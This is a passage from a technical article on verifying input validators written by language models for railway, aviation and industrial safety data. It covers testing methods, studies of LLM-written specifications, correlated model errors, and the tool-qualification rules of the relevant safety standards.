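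How well the reviews work is still unknown. Lecomte and Germain promised a second paper with the numbers of accepted, rejected and reworked items, the most common reasons for rejection, and the time reviewers spent. It does not appear to have come out by early December 2026.

The La Milesse case is a reason to wait for those numbers. A checker told the investigators that nobody questioned the switches because those on high-speed lines were all set to 170, and that he had expected later tests to fill any gaps. Reviewers of Claude's rules could likewise expect the solver to fill gaps in their own checks. In the experiments with temporal logic, people often failed to notice when a formula was wrong.

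CLEARSY makes both the solver and the simulator, and both authors work there. They acknowledge that they chose these tools because the company already uses them, and that they didn't compare alternatives. They also say that Claude sped up the drafting, but give no figure and no comparison with engineers working alone. However, a company that only wanted to advertise would probably not have published a coverage of 22 out of 147.

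The checking program itself can also be proved correct. *A Correct-by-Construction Checker for Validation of Railway Data* (2026) presents such a program, which is competitive in speed with similar tools that have no proof. The proof does not cover the code that reads its input and writes its output. Such a checker would reduce the need to trust a vendor's solver, but not the need to review the rules.

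### A rule for the switches at La Milesse

One of CLEARSY's rules requires every speed in a speed profile to be positive. The faulty data would have passed this rule because 170 is positive. Lecomte and Germain sort the errors in their test station into categories such as beacon placement, faulty links and values outside their range. A wrong speed that is normal elsewhere on the line doesn't fit any of these categories well. The categories come mostly from errors the team planted, so they may not reflect the errors people make when they copy plans.

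A rule that could have caught the error compares two pieces of data. For every route r and every switch s where the route takes the diverging branch:

speed(r) ≤ limit(s)

With a limit of 100 for the switches at La Milesse, the formula requires 170 ≤ 100, which is false, so the solver would report the route. A model could probably draft this rule easily, but finding a trustworthy source for the limit is harder. If the export program took the limit from the file that the operator had typed, both sides could be 170 and the rule would pass, just as the later checks at Hitachi did. The limit would have to come from the technical plans or the type of switch, independently of the typed file, so that the typing error couldn't affect it.

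After the incident, Hitachi changed its process so that people who check the speeds in the generated configuration must now use the original plans instead of the typed file. The company was also considering asking for the plans in digital form, which would remove the need to retype them and give a solver an independent value to compare.

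## How a generated validator is tested against its rule

No program can confirm that code means the same as a rule written as a sentence in a manual. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026), a survey of translation into logic, calls this an open challenge. *FOL-Proof* (2026) describes a partial solution that derives possible readings of the sentence and certifies a formula if it is equivalent to at least one. The method assumes that people would accept every derived reading. If the sentence is ambiguous, the certified reading may not be the one the engineer meant.

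Testers check the validator against something else, such as a person's verdicts on chosen records, a general statement that must hold for every record, or a second program written from the same rule.

### Four methods on the coolant rule

The coolant rule requires 1.5 to 2.2 bar while the pump runs, and the log stores the pressure in kilopascals. The five faulty functions from the first example are joined here by a sixth, which a model could easily write:

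```python
def blank_first(rec):            # looks for a missing value before checking the pump
    if rec["p1"] is None: return False
    if not rec["pump_on"]: return True
    return 1.5 <= rec["p1"] / 100 <= 2.2
```

It differs from the correct function only when the pump is off and the reading is blank, where it wrongly rejects the record.

*Boundary tests* use values at each limit and just outside it, which here are 149, 150, 220 and 221 kPa with the pump on. The rule also has a condition, so the set needs a record with the pump off and zero pressure, and one with the pump on and a blank reading. These six records expose all the faulty functions except `blank_first`, because none of them has a blank reading with the pump off. A person has to supply only six verdicts, but also has to think of every condition that matters.

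*Random tests* can reach combinations that nobody thought of. The difficulty is that somebody has to know the right verdict for each record, and no one will label thousands by hand. A tester can instead write down properties that follow from the rule:

```python
def holds(ok, rec, other_oil):
    if not rec["pump_on"]: return ok(rec)           # pump off: every record passes
    if rec["p1"] is None: return not ok(rec)        # pump on, no reading: fails
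    return ok(rec) == ok({**rec, "p2": other_oil})  # oil pressure makes no difference
```

With enough random records, these properties expose `pump_ignored`, `missing_passes`, `wrong_field` and `blank_first`. They can't expose `wrong_unit` or `strict_limits`, because none of them includes the values 1.5 or 2.2.

If a correct version were available, random records could expose all six, though some much sooner than others. Suppose the pump is on in half the records, 1% of coolant readings are blank, and both pressures are otherwise whole numbers from 0 to 400 kPa. Then `wrong_field` gives a wrong verdict on 1 record in 7, but `strict_limits` on only 1 in 405. A thousand records would have a 92% chance of exposing `strict_limits`, or 22% if the sensor recorded tenths of a kilopascal.

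*Mutation testing* measures the quality of the tests by counting how many mutants, or deliberately damaged copies of a function, they catch. The table gives these counts for the boundary records and for the six records in the first example, which exposed all five of the original faulty functions.

| Change to `coolant_ok` | Records from the first example | Boundary records |
|---|---|---|
| Lower limit strict (`1.5 < bar`) | missed | caught |
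| Upper limit strict (`bar < 2.2`) | caught | caught |
| Lower limit 0.5 instead of 1.5 | missed | caught |
| Upper limit 2.5 instead of 2.2 | missed | caught |
| Pump off gives a rejection | caught | caught |
| Blank check before pump check | missed | missed |

The earlier records caught `strict_limits`, which has both limits wrong, because they include the upper limit, 220 kPa. They don't include the lower limit, 150 kPa, so they would miss a validator with only that limit wrong. The last row shows that the tester also needs a record with the pump off and no reading.

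A perfect mutation score doesn't show that the original function is correct. Suppose a tester starts from `wrong_unit` and tests it with readings of 1, 1.5, 2.2 and 3, believing they are in bar. The function passes and the tests catch the faults seeded in its limits, but the function still rejects every healthy record from the plant.

A *solver* can compare two versions without test records. To compare `coolant_ok` with `strict_limits` while the pump is on, it looks for a value of p1 for which

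(150 ≤ p1 ≤ 220) ≠ (150 < p1 < 220).

The only solutions are 150 and 220, and the solver returns one of them however finely the sensor measures. If the solver reports that no solution exists, this proves that the versions agree on every input, provided they were translated correctly for the solver. When compared with `coolant_ok`, all six faulty functions, including `blank_first`, produce a disagreement.

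Without `coolant_ok`, an engineer can compare the generated function only with another attempt, which may contain the same mistake. For example, none of the tests above would reveal that the sensor measures absolute pressure, because whoever wrote the expected verdicts assumed gauge pressure. If a second version happened to subtract 1 bar for the surrounding air, a solver could find a reading, such as 185 kPa, that the first version accepts and the second rejects. Somebody would then have to look up the sensor's data sheet to see which version is right.

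### Models that write preconditions

A *precondition* states which inputs a function may receive, so it is an input validator. A *postcondition* states what must be true of the output. Richter and Wehrheim (2025), in *Beyond Postconditions*, asked language models to write both from a description. They call the task NL2Contract because the two conditions together form a contract between a function and its caller.

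The experiment used 164 small Python problems from the benchmark HumanEval+, each of which comes with a correct program and a correct precondition. In 92 of them, the precondition restricts more than the input's type. GPT-5 (the chat version), GPT-4o and the 32-billion-parameter CodeQwen 2.5 each wrote ten contracts per problem without seeing the correct program. For comparison, they also wrote ten using an earlier prompt for postconditions only.

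In one problem, the task is to find the largest prime factor of a number that is greater than 1 and not prime. A contract that does not exclude 1 falsely accepts it. To find such errors, Richter and Wehrheim ran CrossHair for up to 60 seconds per contract. CrossHair uses a solver to look for inputs that violate a Python assertion.

| Share of contracts | Both conditions requested | Only postconditions requested |
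|---|---|---|
| Admits a forbidden input | 10.4–12.4% | 75.8–82.0% |
| CrossHair finds no fault | 66.7–81.1% | 11.5–13.4% |

The ranges cover the three models. Each percentage is the share of contracts with at least one false accept, so it doesn't show how many bad inputs would get through in use. The true figures could be higher, since CrossHair may have run out of time before finding a fault. The right-hand column is a poor measure of the models' ability, because that prompt didn't include an instruction to state which inputs were allowed.

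The benchmark's ordinary tests contained only valid inputs, so they couldn't reveal these false accepts. With the older prompt, 86.6% of GPT-5's conditions passed every test, but only 13.0% passed CrossHair's checks.

The study doesn't directly measure how often preconditions reject valid inputs, and its definition would count a precondition that rejected everything as faultless. False rejections by postconditions are easier to estimate. When Richter and Wehrheim supplied the correct precondition, 70.6% to 84.0% of the contracts with both conditions passed, so the other 16% to 29% had a postcondition that rejected at least one correct result.

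CrossHair also found a boundary error that a person had overlooked. In another set of programs, a square-root function is documented as returning a result precise up to a given tolerance. The models wrote this as a requirement that the error be below the tolerance. For the root of 2 with a tolerance of 0.25, the reference program returns 1.5, whose square is 2.25, so the error is exactly 0.25. The program used `<=` where the models had written `<`, and somebody had to decide which was right.

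### Conditions that pass and miss the fault

*POSTCONDBENCH* (Zhang and Zhai, 2026) measured both kinds of error in postconditions for larger programs. The benchmark has 420 functions from 121 open-source projects, half in Python and half in Java, and averages about 24 mutants per function. Zhang and Zhai call a set of postconditions *correct* if the original function never violates it during the tests. A correct set is also *complete* if every mutant violates it during the tests.

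Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest share of correct sets, those that never refused a correct result in the tests, at 62.9%. Only 20.7% of all its sets were complete, meaning that they also rejected every faulty program. For GPT-5, 48.3% of sets were correct and 25.5% were complete. Therefore, 67% of Claude's correct sets and 47% of GPT-5's accepted at least one faulty program.

Zhang and Zhai examined 50 mutants that the two models' conditions had missed. In 78% of cases, the condition constrained the returned value too loosely, often checking only its type or whether it fell within a broad range.

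In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had six models write specifications for the 164 HumanEval problems in Rocq, a language for machine-checked proofs. They found a different bottleneck. A Rocq specification may not be executable, so deciding whether it accepts a single example can require a proof. To look for false rejects, they used about 756 correct input-output pairs per problem. To look for false accepts, they used ten incorrect pairs per problem, which they made by running mutated programs.

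Gemini 3 Pro did best. Of its 164 specifications, 128 had valid syntax, 100 provably accepted the first correct pair, and 46 (28%) provably accepted every correct pair. None of the 46 provably accepted an incorrect pair. The share that accepted every correct pair was about 15% for both GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

These percentages understate the quality of the specifications, perhaps by a lot. Gemini also had to find the proofs, and when it tried to do this for specifications that experts had written and reviewed, it succeeded on all the correct pairs for only 50 of 164 (30.5%). A failed proof can therefore mean either a bad specification or a weak prover. The absence of false accepts is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the test skipped the proof when the model judged that a specification would reject the incorrect pair. Testing a Python validator avoids these problems, because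 running the function immediately shows whether it accepts or rejects an input.

Specifications written by people aren't always right either. In *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier*, Feng, Kurin and colleagues (2026) ran random tests on the reference specifications of two published benchmarks. For each example, they checked that the specification accepted the intended output, then searched for any other output it accepted. With some help from an automated prover, they found defects in 16 of 189 specifications (8.5%) in one benchmark. Random testing found 13 of those 16 in nine minutes. In the other benchmark, random tests alone found defects in 18 of 161 specifications (11.2%). Most of the defective specifications were too weak.

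Comparing such studies is confusing because they use "sound" and "complete" to mean different things. *interwhen* (2026), which describes a system that turns written policies into code, gives the terms another pair of meanings.

| Source | Term | Meaning in terms of verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Richter and Wehrheim | sound | no false accepts by the precondition, no false rejects by the postcondition |
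| Richter and Wehrheim | complete | no false accepts of faulty programs |
| Zhang and Zhai | correct | no false rejects in the tests |
| Zhang and Zhai | complete | correct, and no false accepts among the mutants |
| Feng and colleagues | sound | no false rejects |
| Feng and colleagues | complete | no false accepts |
| *interwhen* | sound | neither kind of error on any input |
| *interwhen* | complete | every rule has a validator, which is full coverage |

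A validator that accepts every input would be "sound" as Feng and colleagues use the word, but Richter and Wehrheim would call it an unsound precondition unless every input was valid.

### When code and tests share a mistake

If one model writes a validator and its tests, both can contain the same misreading, such as treating `p1` as a value in bar, and every test will still pass.

In a system built by Feng and colleagues, a model writes a specification and about ten examples, and another model call reviews the result. For one benchmark, seven of 188 specifications passed the review despite containing an error or an unjustified restriction. Random tests caught two of them. Three of the remaining five were wrong in edge cases, such as one that applied a limit on the input to the output as well. The model's own examples happened to stay within the invented limits, so tests based on them could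 not reveal the errors.

One remedy is to hide the code from the model that judges it. In *Inferring Code Correctness from Specification*, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) run the program on several inputs and ask a model whether each output fits the description. In their example, Alice moves first in a coin game and should win, but the program outputs "Bob". A model that was shown the program followed its logic and approved it, but when given only the description, the input and that output, the model identified the contradiction. On two sets of contest problems, this method improved a standard measure of agreement with the true labels by up to 39% over asking about the code directly.

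For the coolant rule, the equivalent is to show a second model the sentence and a line such as "pump on, coolant at 185 kPa, rejected". The line has to include the unit, because given only `p1 = 185`, the second model may assume the same wrong unit as the first.

Tests that existed before the validator are better still. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations*, Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026) had models write specifications for 110 programs that already had tests. The programs were in Dafny, a language whose verifier can check a test against the specification alone, without using the code. If the specification was too weak to imply the expected result, the test failed. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 together produced specifications and proofs that passed for 98.2% of the programs within eight repairs. The repair prompt had to include an instruction not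 to delete the tests. A plant may already have similar material, such as readings from past incidents that an engineer has judged.

### Programs written separately fail together

Using a second model seems like an obvious way to avoid shared mistakes. Engineers tried the same idea with people decades ago and called it *N-version programming*. Several teams each write a program from the same specification, and the result that a majority of the programs produce is used as the output. If three versions each fail independently on 1% of inputs, at least two fail together on about 0.03%.

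In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Without talking to one another, 27 programmers at two universities each wrote a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. On a million random inputs, the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes the experiment and repeats it with AI agents.

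Ron and colleagues gave the same specification to five agent systems running 23 models and asked for versions in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed an entry test of 200 cases. On a million further inputs, 27 of the 48 made no mistakes. The other 21 failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their failures were independent. At least two programs failed on each of 429 inputs, compared with about 115 such inputs expected from their individual failure rates.

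Most of the failing programs made the same geometrical mistake. Under the specification, they had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be far larger than necessary. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), that circle has a radius of 13, but a circle of radius 5 can contain them. Writing the program in another language didn't help much. In 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, both programs had failures, and in 81 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs.

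Voting still reduced the average number of failures per million from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. However, one bad program caused more than half of all the individual failures, and two other programs can easily outvote it. The worst group of three failed 419 times, probably because at least two of its programs shared the circle mistake.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers 224 contest problems and twelve models. Groups of three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have given, and groups of five achieved 44%. Groups written entirely by one model achieved less than 30%. With five programs, average reliability rose from 0.88 to 0.91.

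Similar results come from multiple-choice questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Some agreement is inevitable when there are only a few wrong options, but random guessing would produce much less. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to share their errors. An engineer therefore can't count on a second good model to notice the first one's mistakes, even though better models should make fewer of them.

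For validators, finding disagreements between versions is often more useful than taking a majority vote. When two versions of the coolant check give different results for 150 kPa, an engineer can reread the rule. A majority vote among three versions may reject the correct one without anyone rereading the rule.

### Redundant translation at Amazon

In *redundant translation*, several models translate the same sentence into logic and a solver compares the results. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues, first appeared November 2025) describes how Amazon uses it in Automated Reasoning checks, a commercial service that checks a chatbot's answers against a company's policy.

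Before the service is used, a language model translates the policy into logical rules, which experts can inspect and test. Once it is in use, three models separately translate each chatbot answer into premises and a conclusion. By default, all three translations must support the same claim before a solver checks whether the conclusion follows from the policy. If they don't, the service reports the answer as ambiguous and shows a situation that fits one translation but not another.

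The table shows the results on questions about public policies, counting an unsupported answer that the service calls valid as a false accept.

| Setting | False accepts | False rejects |
|---|---|---|
| One translation | 27 of 558 (4.8%) | 814 of 1,131 (72.0%) |
| Three translations, all must agree | 10 of 558 (1.8%) | 962 of 1,131 (85.1%) |

Requiring agreement removed almost two thirds of the false accepts, but the service then failed to confirm 85% of the valid answers. An and colleagues report 99.4% "soundness", which they define as 1 minus the share of false accepts among all decisions, so a service that never approved anything would score 100%. Their focus on avoiding false accepts is reasonable for a company that could be liable for a wrong promise, but an engineer with thousands of valid records a day couldn't work with that false-reject rate.

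The ten remaining false accepts also show that unanimous models can be wrong, unless the fault was in the policy rules. Those rules correspond to a generated validator, and a mistake in them affects every answer, however many models translate it. To catch such mistakes, the service relies on consistency checks, generated test cases and optional human review.

In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett propose a kind of redundancy that takes less work. A model translates a rule into logic, then back into words, then into logic again, and a solver compares the two formulas. If they differ, a translation changed the meaning. But if the first formula has the wrong range, such as 1.5 to 2.2 kilopascals, the sentence made from it will probably repeat the error, and the formulas will match.

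When several translations differ, the obvious way to choose one is to group equivalent formulas and take a formula from the largest group. *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) tested this method on 20 security rules at Amazon, and experts judged the chosen formula unsafe in 25% of the cases.

Their alternative is to arrange the formulas from strict to lenient and examine the differences. For the coolant rule, `strict_limits` is the strictest of three versions. `coolant_ok` also accepts readings exactly at a limit, and `missing_passes` accepts those as well as blank readings while the pump runs. Choosing among them requires deciding whether the pressure may be exactly 1.5 or 2.2 bar and whether a record may pass without a reading.

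Acar and Goldweber have a language model answer these questions from the rule and its context. The search starts with a strict formula and moves to a more lenient one only if the model confirms that the additional cases are allowed. A wrong "no" leaves the validator too strict, and a wrong "yes" can make it accept cases that break the rule. The choice of formula was safe in all 20 cases, but a review of suspicious cases among 152 further rules found at least three unsafe choices. An engineer could answer the questions instead.

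### The 3/n bound

The 20 safe cases and the three later failures don't contradict each other, because 20 successes are weak evidence. If a method fails with probability p, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n,

since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n tests without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. For 20 tests, the bound is about 15%. Showing that a validator fails at most once in a thousand records takes about 3,000 tests, all of them passed.

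The entry test used by Ron and colleagues shows the limit of random testing. Passing its 200 random cases supports an upper bound of 1.5% on a program's failure rate, and the worst program they admitted failed on 1.05% of inputs. A program with that failure rate passes 200 random cases about 12% of the time.

False accepts and false rejects need separate bounds. Suppose a validator correctly classifies all 10,000 coolant records in a log, 20 of which are invalid. The 9,980 valid records limit the false-reject rate to about 0.03%, but the 20 invalid ones limit the false-accept rate only to about 15%. To lower that limit to 0.1%, the tester needs 3,000 invalid records. If invalid records are equally rare, collecting that many would take a log of 1.5 million records, or more than 17 days at one record per second. The tester also needs the correct verdict for each record.

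Even that calculation is too optimistic, because it assumes that the tests are independent. If a leak keeps the pressure low for five minutes, the log gains 300 invalid records, but they are so nearly identical that they amount to little more than one test. Artificial records are quicker to make, but then the bound applies only to the mixture of records that the tester invented. The bound also applies only to the version of the validator that was tested, so the tester needs new held-out data after every repair.

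The bound also holds only if future data resemble the test data. `strict_limits` would pass 3,000 records from a plant whose pressure stays close to 1.85 bar. If the operator later lowers the normal pressure to exactly 1.5 bar (150 kPa), the same function will wrongly reject almost every record. A boundary test at that pressure would have caught the fault before the change.

Boundary tests won't reveal that a new sensor reports in bar, because the test records still contain kilopascals. A program can detect this kind of change by comparing new readings with old ones. If typical values of `p1` drop from 185 to 1.85 overnight, an engineer should check the sensor before trusting any verdict.

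## What safety standards ask of a generated validator

Tests can show that a validator handles every boundary value, or that it processed 3,000 records without a failure, but they can't show whether that is enough evidence to rely on it. Under safety standards, how much evidence is enough depends on the harm an undetected error could do. *Tool qualification* is the evidence these standards require before a company may rely on a tool's output without checking it.

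The railway and aviation standards classify a tool by the effects of its errors and have no separate class for tools written by a language model. A company can therefore use a generated validator without qualifying the model, provided that people independently verify the code. This is far more practical than qualifying a hosted model, but trust in the validator then depends on how well they verify it.

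### Grading a tool by the harm it can do

CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), the European standard EN 50716 for railway software, sorts tools into three classes. (It also uses the word "validator", but for a person who confirms that software meets its users' needs.)

| Class | What an error in the tool can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | nothing to the code or data of the system | text editor |
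| T2 | leave a defect undiscovered, but not create one | static analysis tool |
| T3 | put a defect into the code or data | compiler |

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has the same three classes, as Boulanger (2016), in *Qualification*, points out.

A program that checks beacon positions before anyone loads them into a signalling system is a T2 tool, because any error it misses, such as two beacons too close together, was already in the data. A program that also corrects the positions it rejects is a T3 tool, because it can make correct data wrong. For T2 tools in safety-related projects, the company must identify how the tool could fail and how the company will handle those failures, keep a manual that defines the tool's behaviour, and use only versions it has justified. T3 tools also need evidence that their output is correct or that somebody will detect the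 errors in it.

Aviation has a finer scale. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, sets a tool qualification level (TQL) by combining three criteria with the level of the software, which runs from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to D, where its effects would be minor. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, lists the resulting TQLs, and DO-330 defines what each one requires.

| Criterion | A | B | C | D |
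|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The tool's output is part of the airborne software and could contain an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| 2. The tool could miss an error, and its result also replaces or reduces other checks | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| 3. The tool could miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

Whether criterion 2 or criterion 3 applies depends on what the company does with the result. Suppose a validator confirms that every value in a parameter file is within its limits. If the validator replaces a person who compared the values by hand, criterion 3 applies. If the company also drops its tests of how the software responds to values outside the limits, because the validator has ruled out such values, criterion 2 applies.

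TQL-1 has 76 objectives and TQL-5 only 14, according to the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), an educational paper without official force. TQL-5 requires no evidence of how the tool was developed, so it makes no difference whether a person or a language model wrote it. At TQL-4, the company must describe everything the tool does and verify the tool against that description (Pothon, *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*, 2013). A second paper from the Forum adds that tools used to build a tool at TQL-1 to TQL-4 also need qualification, unless somebody verifies their output. A model that wrote a criterion 2 validator for level A or B software would therefore come within the scope of DO-330.

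ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, uses two assessments to set a tool's confidence level. *Tool impact* is TI1 if a malfunctioning tool can neither introduce nor miss an error in a safety-related part, and TI2 otherwise. *Tool error detection* is TD1 if there is high confidence that the malfunction will be prevented or caught, TD2 if the confidence is medium, and TD3 if it is low. A tool rated TI1 or TD1 gets tool confidence level 1 and needs no qualification. A tool rated TI2 gets level 2 if its error detection is TD2, and level 3 if it is TD3. Eclipse, an open-source software foundation, describes level 3 as the case where users trust a tool without verifying all its results.

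A validator that could miss a wrong axle-load limit is rated TI2. It may still be rated TD1 and need nothing more if engineers later test every limit on the vehicle, but it is rated TD3 if it is the last check before production.

### The model, the engine and the validator

A generated check involves three pieces of software that need different evidence: the language model that wrote it, the engine that runs it (Python or a solver, for example), and the validator itself. Their classes also depend on when the check acts. Under EN 50716, a tool that remains part of the system in operation counts as ordinary software, not as a tool, and must meet the standard's requirements for software. Applied to the coolant rule, this gives:

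| | Overnight check of data | Check that stops the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | T2, because its mistakes can only hide errors in the data | T3, because it writes code for the running system |
| Engine | T2 | part of the safety software |
| Validator | T2 | part of the safety software |

The definitions don't mention tools that write other tools, so the model's place in the middle column is an interpretation.

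A certificate for one of the three doesn't cover the others. The T2 certificate for CLEARSY's solver supports the claim that the solver evaluates rules correctly, but not the claim that Claude wrote the right rules or that the export program delivered the right data.

Moving a validator from the overnight report into the running system also changes what counts as correct. `coolant_ok` allows no grace period, so the overnight report lists a few low readings from each start-up, which an engineer can ignore. If the same function could stop the pump, it would do so at every start, before the pressure had time to build. One lost sensor message would also stop the pump. If an interlock let the pump start only after `pump_ignored` passed, the pump could never start, because the check fails when the pump is off and the pressure is zero.

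In the overnight report, false accepts are the main danger, while false rejects waste time. In a running safety function, false rejects can be dangerous too, because one that stops a coolant pump may cause equipment to overheat. So a company can't reuse the evidence from the report to justify the interlock.

### Why qualifying the model is hard

A company could try to show that the model writes correct validators, and then use them without checking each one. EN 50716 accepts several kinds of evidence for a T3 tool, including a documented history of successful use, tests of the tool against its specification, and comparison with a different tool.

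A hosted language model fits these requirements poorly. No manual defines which function it should return for a given sentence. A history of use must identify successive versions, and each new version needs evidence that it is unlikely to contain significant new faults. According to CENELEC, a credible list of the changes and an analysis of the tests performed on them can provide this evidence. Customers rarely get such a list when a provider retrains a model. In the experiments on eligibility rules, scores changed within a month while the model names stayed the same, and one model was no longer available.

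Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) describe a similar difficulty with language models that help control cars, where the company deploying the model has to assure something another company developed for general purposes. *Artificial Intelligence And Software Assurance*, a chapter of NASA's software handbook, lists drift and supply chain changes among the ways AI differs from conventional software.

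Running an open-weight model on the company's own computers would stop the unannounced changes, but the company would still have to identify the failures that could get into the tool's output. This is difficult even for a compiler, where the definition of the programming language limits the list. If the tool is a model that reads ordinary sentences, the list would have to include every way to misread them, and the six faulty coolant functions cover only the mistakes that somebody thought of.

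Statistics can't easily replace the list. If a model formalized all 147 rules in CLEARSY's catalogue and experts confirmed that every one was correct, its error rate could still be as high as about 2% by the 3/n bound, or about three wrong rules in another catalogue of the same size. To show an error rate below one in a thousand, experts would have to check about 3,000 validators without finding a mistake, which is the work that qualification was meant to save.

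The problem is easier if the model only fills in a table, as suggested earlier for IDS files, and an ordinary program turns each row into code. A company can qualify that program because it has a specification, and people then only have to check the table.

### What verifying the code requires

The alternative is to treat the model's output as untrusted. According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a tool that could introduce an error does not need qualification if somebody independently verifies its output. Most aerospace projects already handle compilers this way, relying on tests of the compiled program. Similarly, when a tool replaces manual work, EN 50716 allows the tool's output to go through the same steps as if a person had produced it.

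This removes the need to qualify the model, but not the validator. Independently verifying a validator's verdict means repeating the check, so a company that wants to stop checking beacon distances by hand must qualify the validator or have another reason to trust it.

EN 50716 describes how a company can justify using an untrusted compiler, and the same conditions suit generated code. The tests must reach nearly all of the code, and people must check any part the tests can't reach. The checks must be able to find the kinds of error a faulty compiler would make. Anyone who recompiles the program must repeat all the checks.

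For a generated validator, the last condition means *freezing* the code. The company stores the exact file, the Python version and the tests, and runs that file every time. Sending the same prompt to the model again produces a new program, even if it looks the same.

The company also has to trace each part of the code to its source. For `coolant_ok`, this takes four rows:

| Code | Source |
|---|---|
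| returns `True` if the pump is off | "while the pump runs" |
| returns `False` if `p1` is blank | decision by the process engineer |
| divides `p1` by 100 | the plant's description of its data |
| `1.5 <= bar <= 2.2` | "between 1.5 and 2.2 bar", and a decision that the limits themselves pass |

Two of the four rows depend on decisions that aren't in the rule. Without the table, a reviewer could easily assume that the treatment of blank readings came from the manual. If a requirement or piece of the implementation can't be adequately traced, EN 50716 requires the company to show that it has no bearing on safety. Tracing the other way, from each clause to its code, reveals rules that have no validator.

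EN 50716 requires an independent reviewer, so the people who write the requirements, design the software or implement it may not verify it. The engineer who prompted the model and accepted its code is the closest thing to an implementer, so someone else must review it. A second language model can't be the reviewer, because the company must name the personnel responsible. One purpose of separating the roles is to keep people from sharing a misconception. Models also tend to make the same mistakes, so a second model's review wouldn't fully achieve this even if the standard allowed it.

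Finally, every change needs an analysis of which checks to repeat, and somebody must authorize it before anyone carries it out. Some changes affect the validator without touching its code:

| Change | Effect on the code | Checks to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The manual raises the upper limit to 2.4 bar | one number | review, and all tests with new boundary values of 240 and 241 kPa |
| A new sensor reports in bar | the conversion | comparison with a reference gauge, review, all tests |
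| The plant installs a new version of Python | none | all tests |
| The provider updates the language model | none | none, unless someone generates the validator again |

The last row shows the main advantage of this approach over qualifying the model. A provider can change or withdraw the model without affecting validators already in use.

### If the model also wrote the check

Samani and Atkeson argue that an independently verified mechanism protects a system from certain errors, however unreliable its language model is. In their example, GPT-4 plans how to rearrange blocks, and only 40 of its 100 first plans are valid. A validator checks each plan against the rules of the task, so the robot carries out none of the 60 invalid ones. A worse model would give the robot fewer usable plans, but the validator would still block the invalid ones.

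The argument can be written as a product:

share of invalid plans executed = share of invalid plans × false-accept rate of the validator

If the false-accept rate is zero, the first factor doesn't matter. People wrote the validator in this example, and Samani and Atkeson require that such a validator never approve a violation. If a language model writes the validator instead, the false-accept rate is unknown until someone verifies the code. The rate may also be highest for the same mistakes that the model makes in its plans.

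Suppose a model chooses a target pressure of 2 bar for the coolant pump but enters it as 2 in a field that holds kilopascals. `coolant_ok` rejects the value because 2 kPa is only 0.02 bar. But if the model also wrote the validator and made the same mistake there, the validator is `wrong_unit`, which accepts 2 and rejects the correct value of 200.

Under EN 50716, a company can justify a T3 tool by having an independent tool that works on different principles check its output. The standard's example is a program that checks the rules for positioning beacons. Using the same model to generate both the positions and the checking program would weaken that justification considerably.

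Lecomte and Germain summarize their position as "AI proposes, the formal oracle disposes, the human confirms". The "oracle" is mainly the solver, which Claude didn't write. But the solver applies rules that Claude drafted, so at first Claude supplies part of the standard for judging its own proposals. Among the remaining risks, Lecomte and Germain list wrong rules that let errors through, missing rules, changes in the model's abilities, and *prompt injection*, in which text from an engineer contains instructions that misdirect the model.

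Their position is sound for what Claude might do after the review, such as proposing a change to the track data, because once signalling engineers have confirmed a rule, the solver can reject a bad proposal from any model. But the solver can't compare a rule with the clause it came from, so only the last part of the slogan offers much protection for the rules themselves.

### NASA researchers' doubts about supervision

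Human review is therefore essential, but two NASA researchers question how much can safely depend on it. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Lehman (2025) surveyed 14 works on language models that write or criticize arguments that a system is safe. Eight measured how well the models did. Some tested a model on notation it could have learned from online manuals. Others compared its output with published examples, which may have been in its training data and were far smaller than real safety arguments. In one study, a model found more than half of the known objections to an argument about the Large Hadron Collider. Graydon and Lehman concluded that nobody had shown that such tools work for full safety arguments, and that the tools were still "experimental".

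The models in that survey are now old, and a validator is easier to evaluate than an argument because anyone can run it on test data. But the survey's point about people doesn't depend on the model. Supervising a tool is a different task from doing the work, and nobody knows how well engineers supervise. Thinking is the hard part of safety work, and automation may tempt people to skip it. An engineer reviewing a finished `coolant_ok` may read past the line that handles a blank reading, whereas writing it by hand would have forced them to decide what a blank reading means.

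The experiments with temporal logic support this concern, since people often accepted rules that allowed failure. But people also make mistakes without a model, and the first checker of the speed data for La Milesse missed 11 of 34 known errors. Graydon and Lehman accept that the right comparison is with the alternatives, and suggest giving people better checklists and patterns as one of them.

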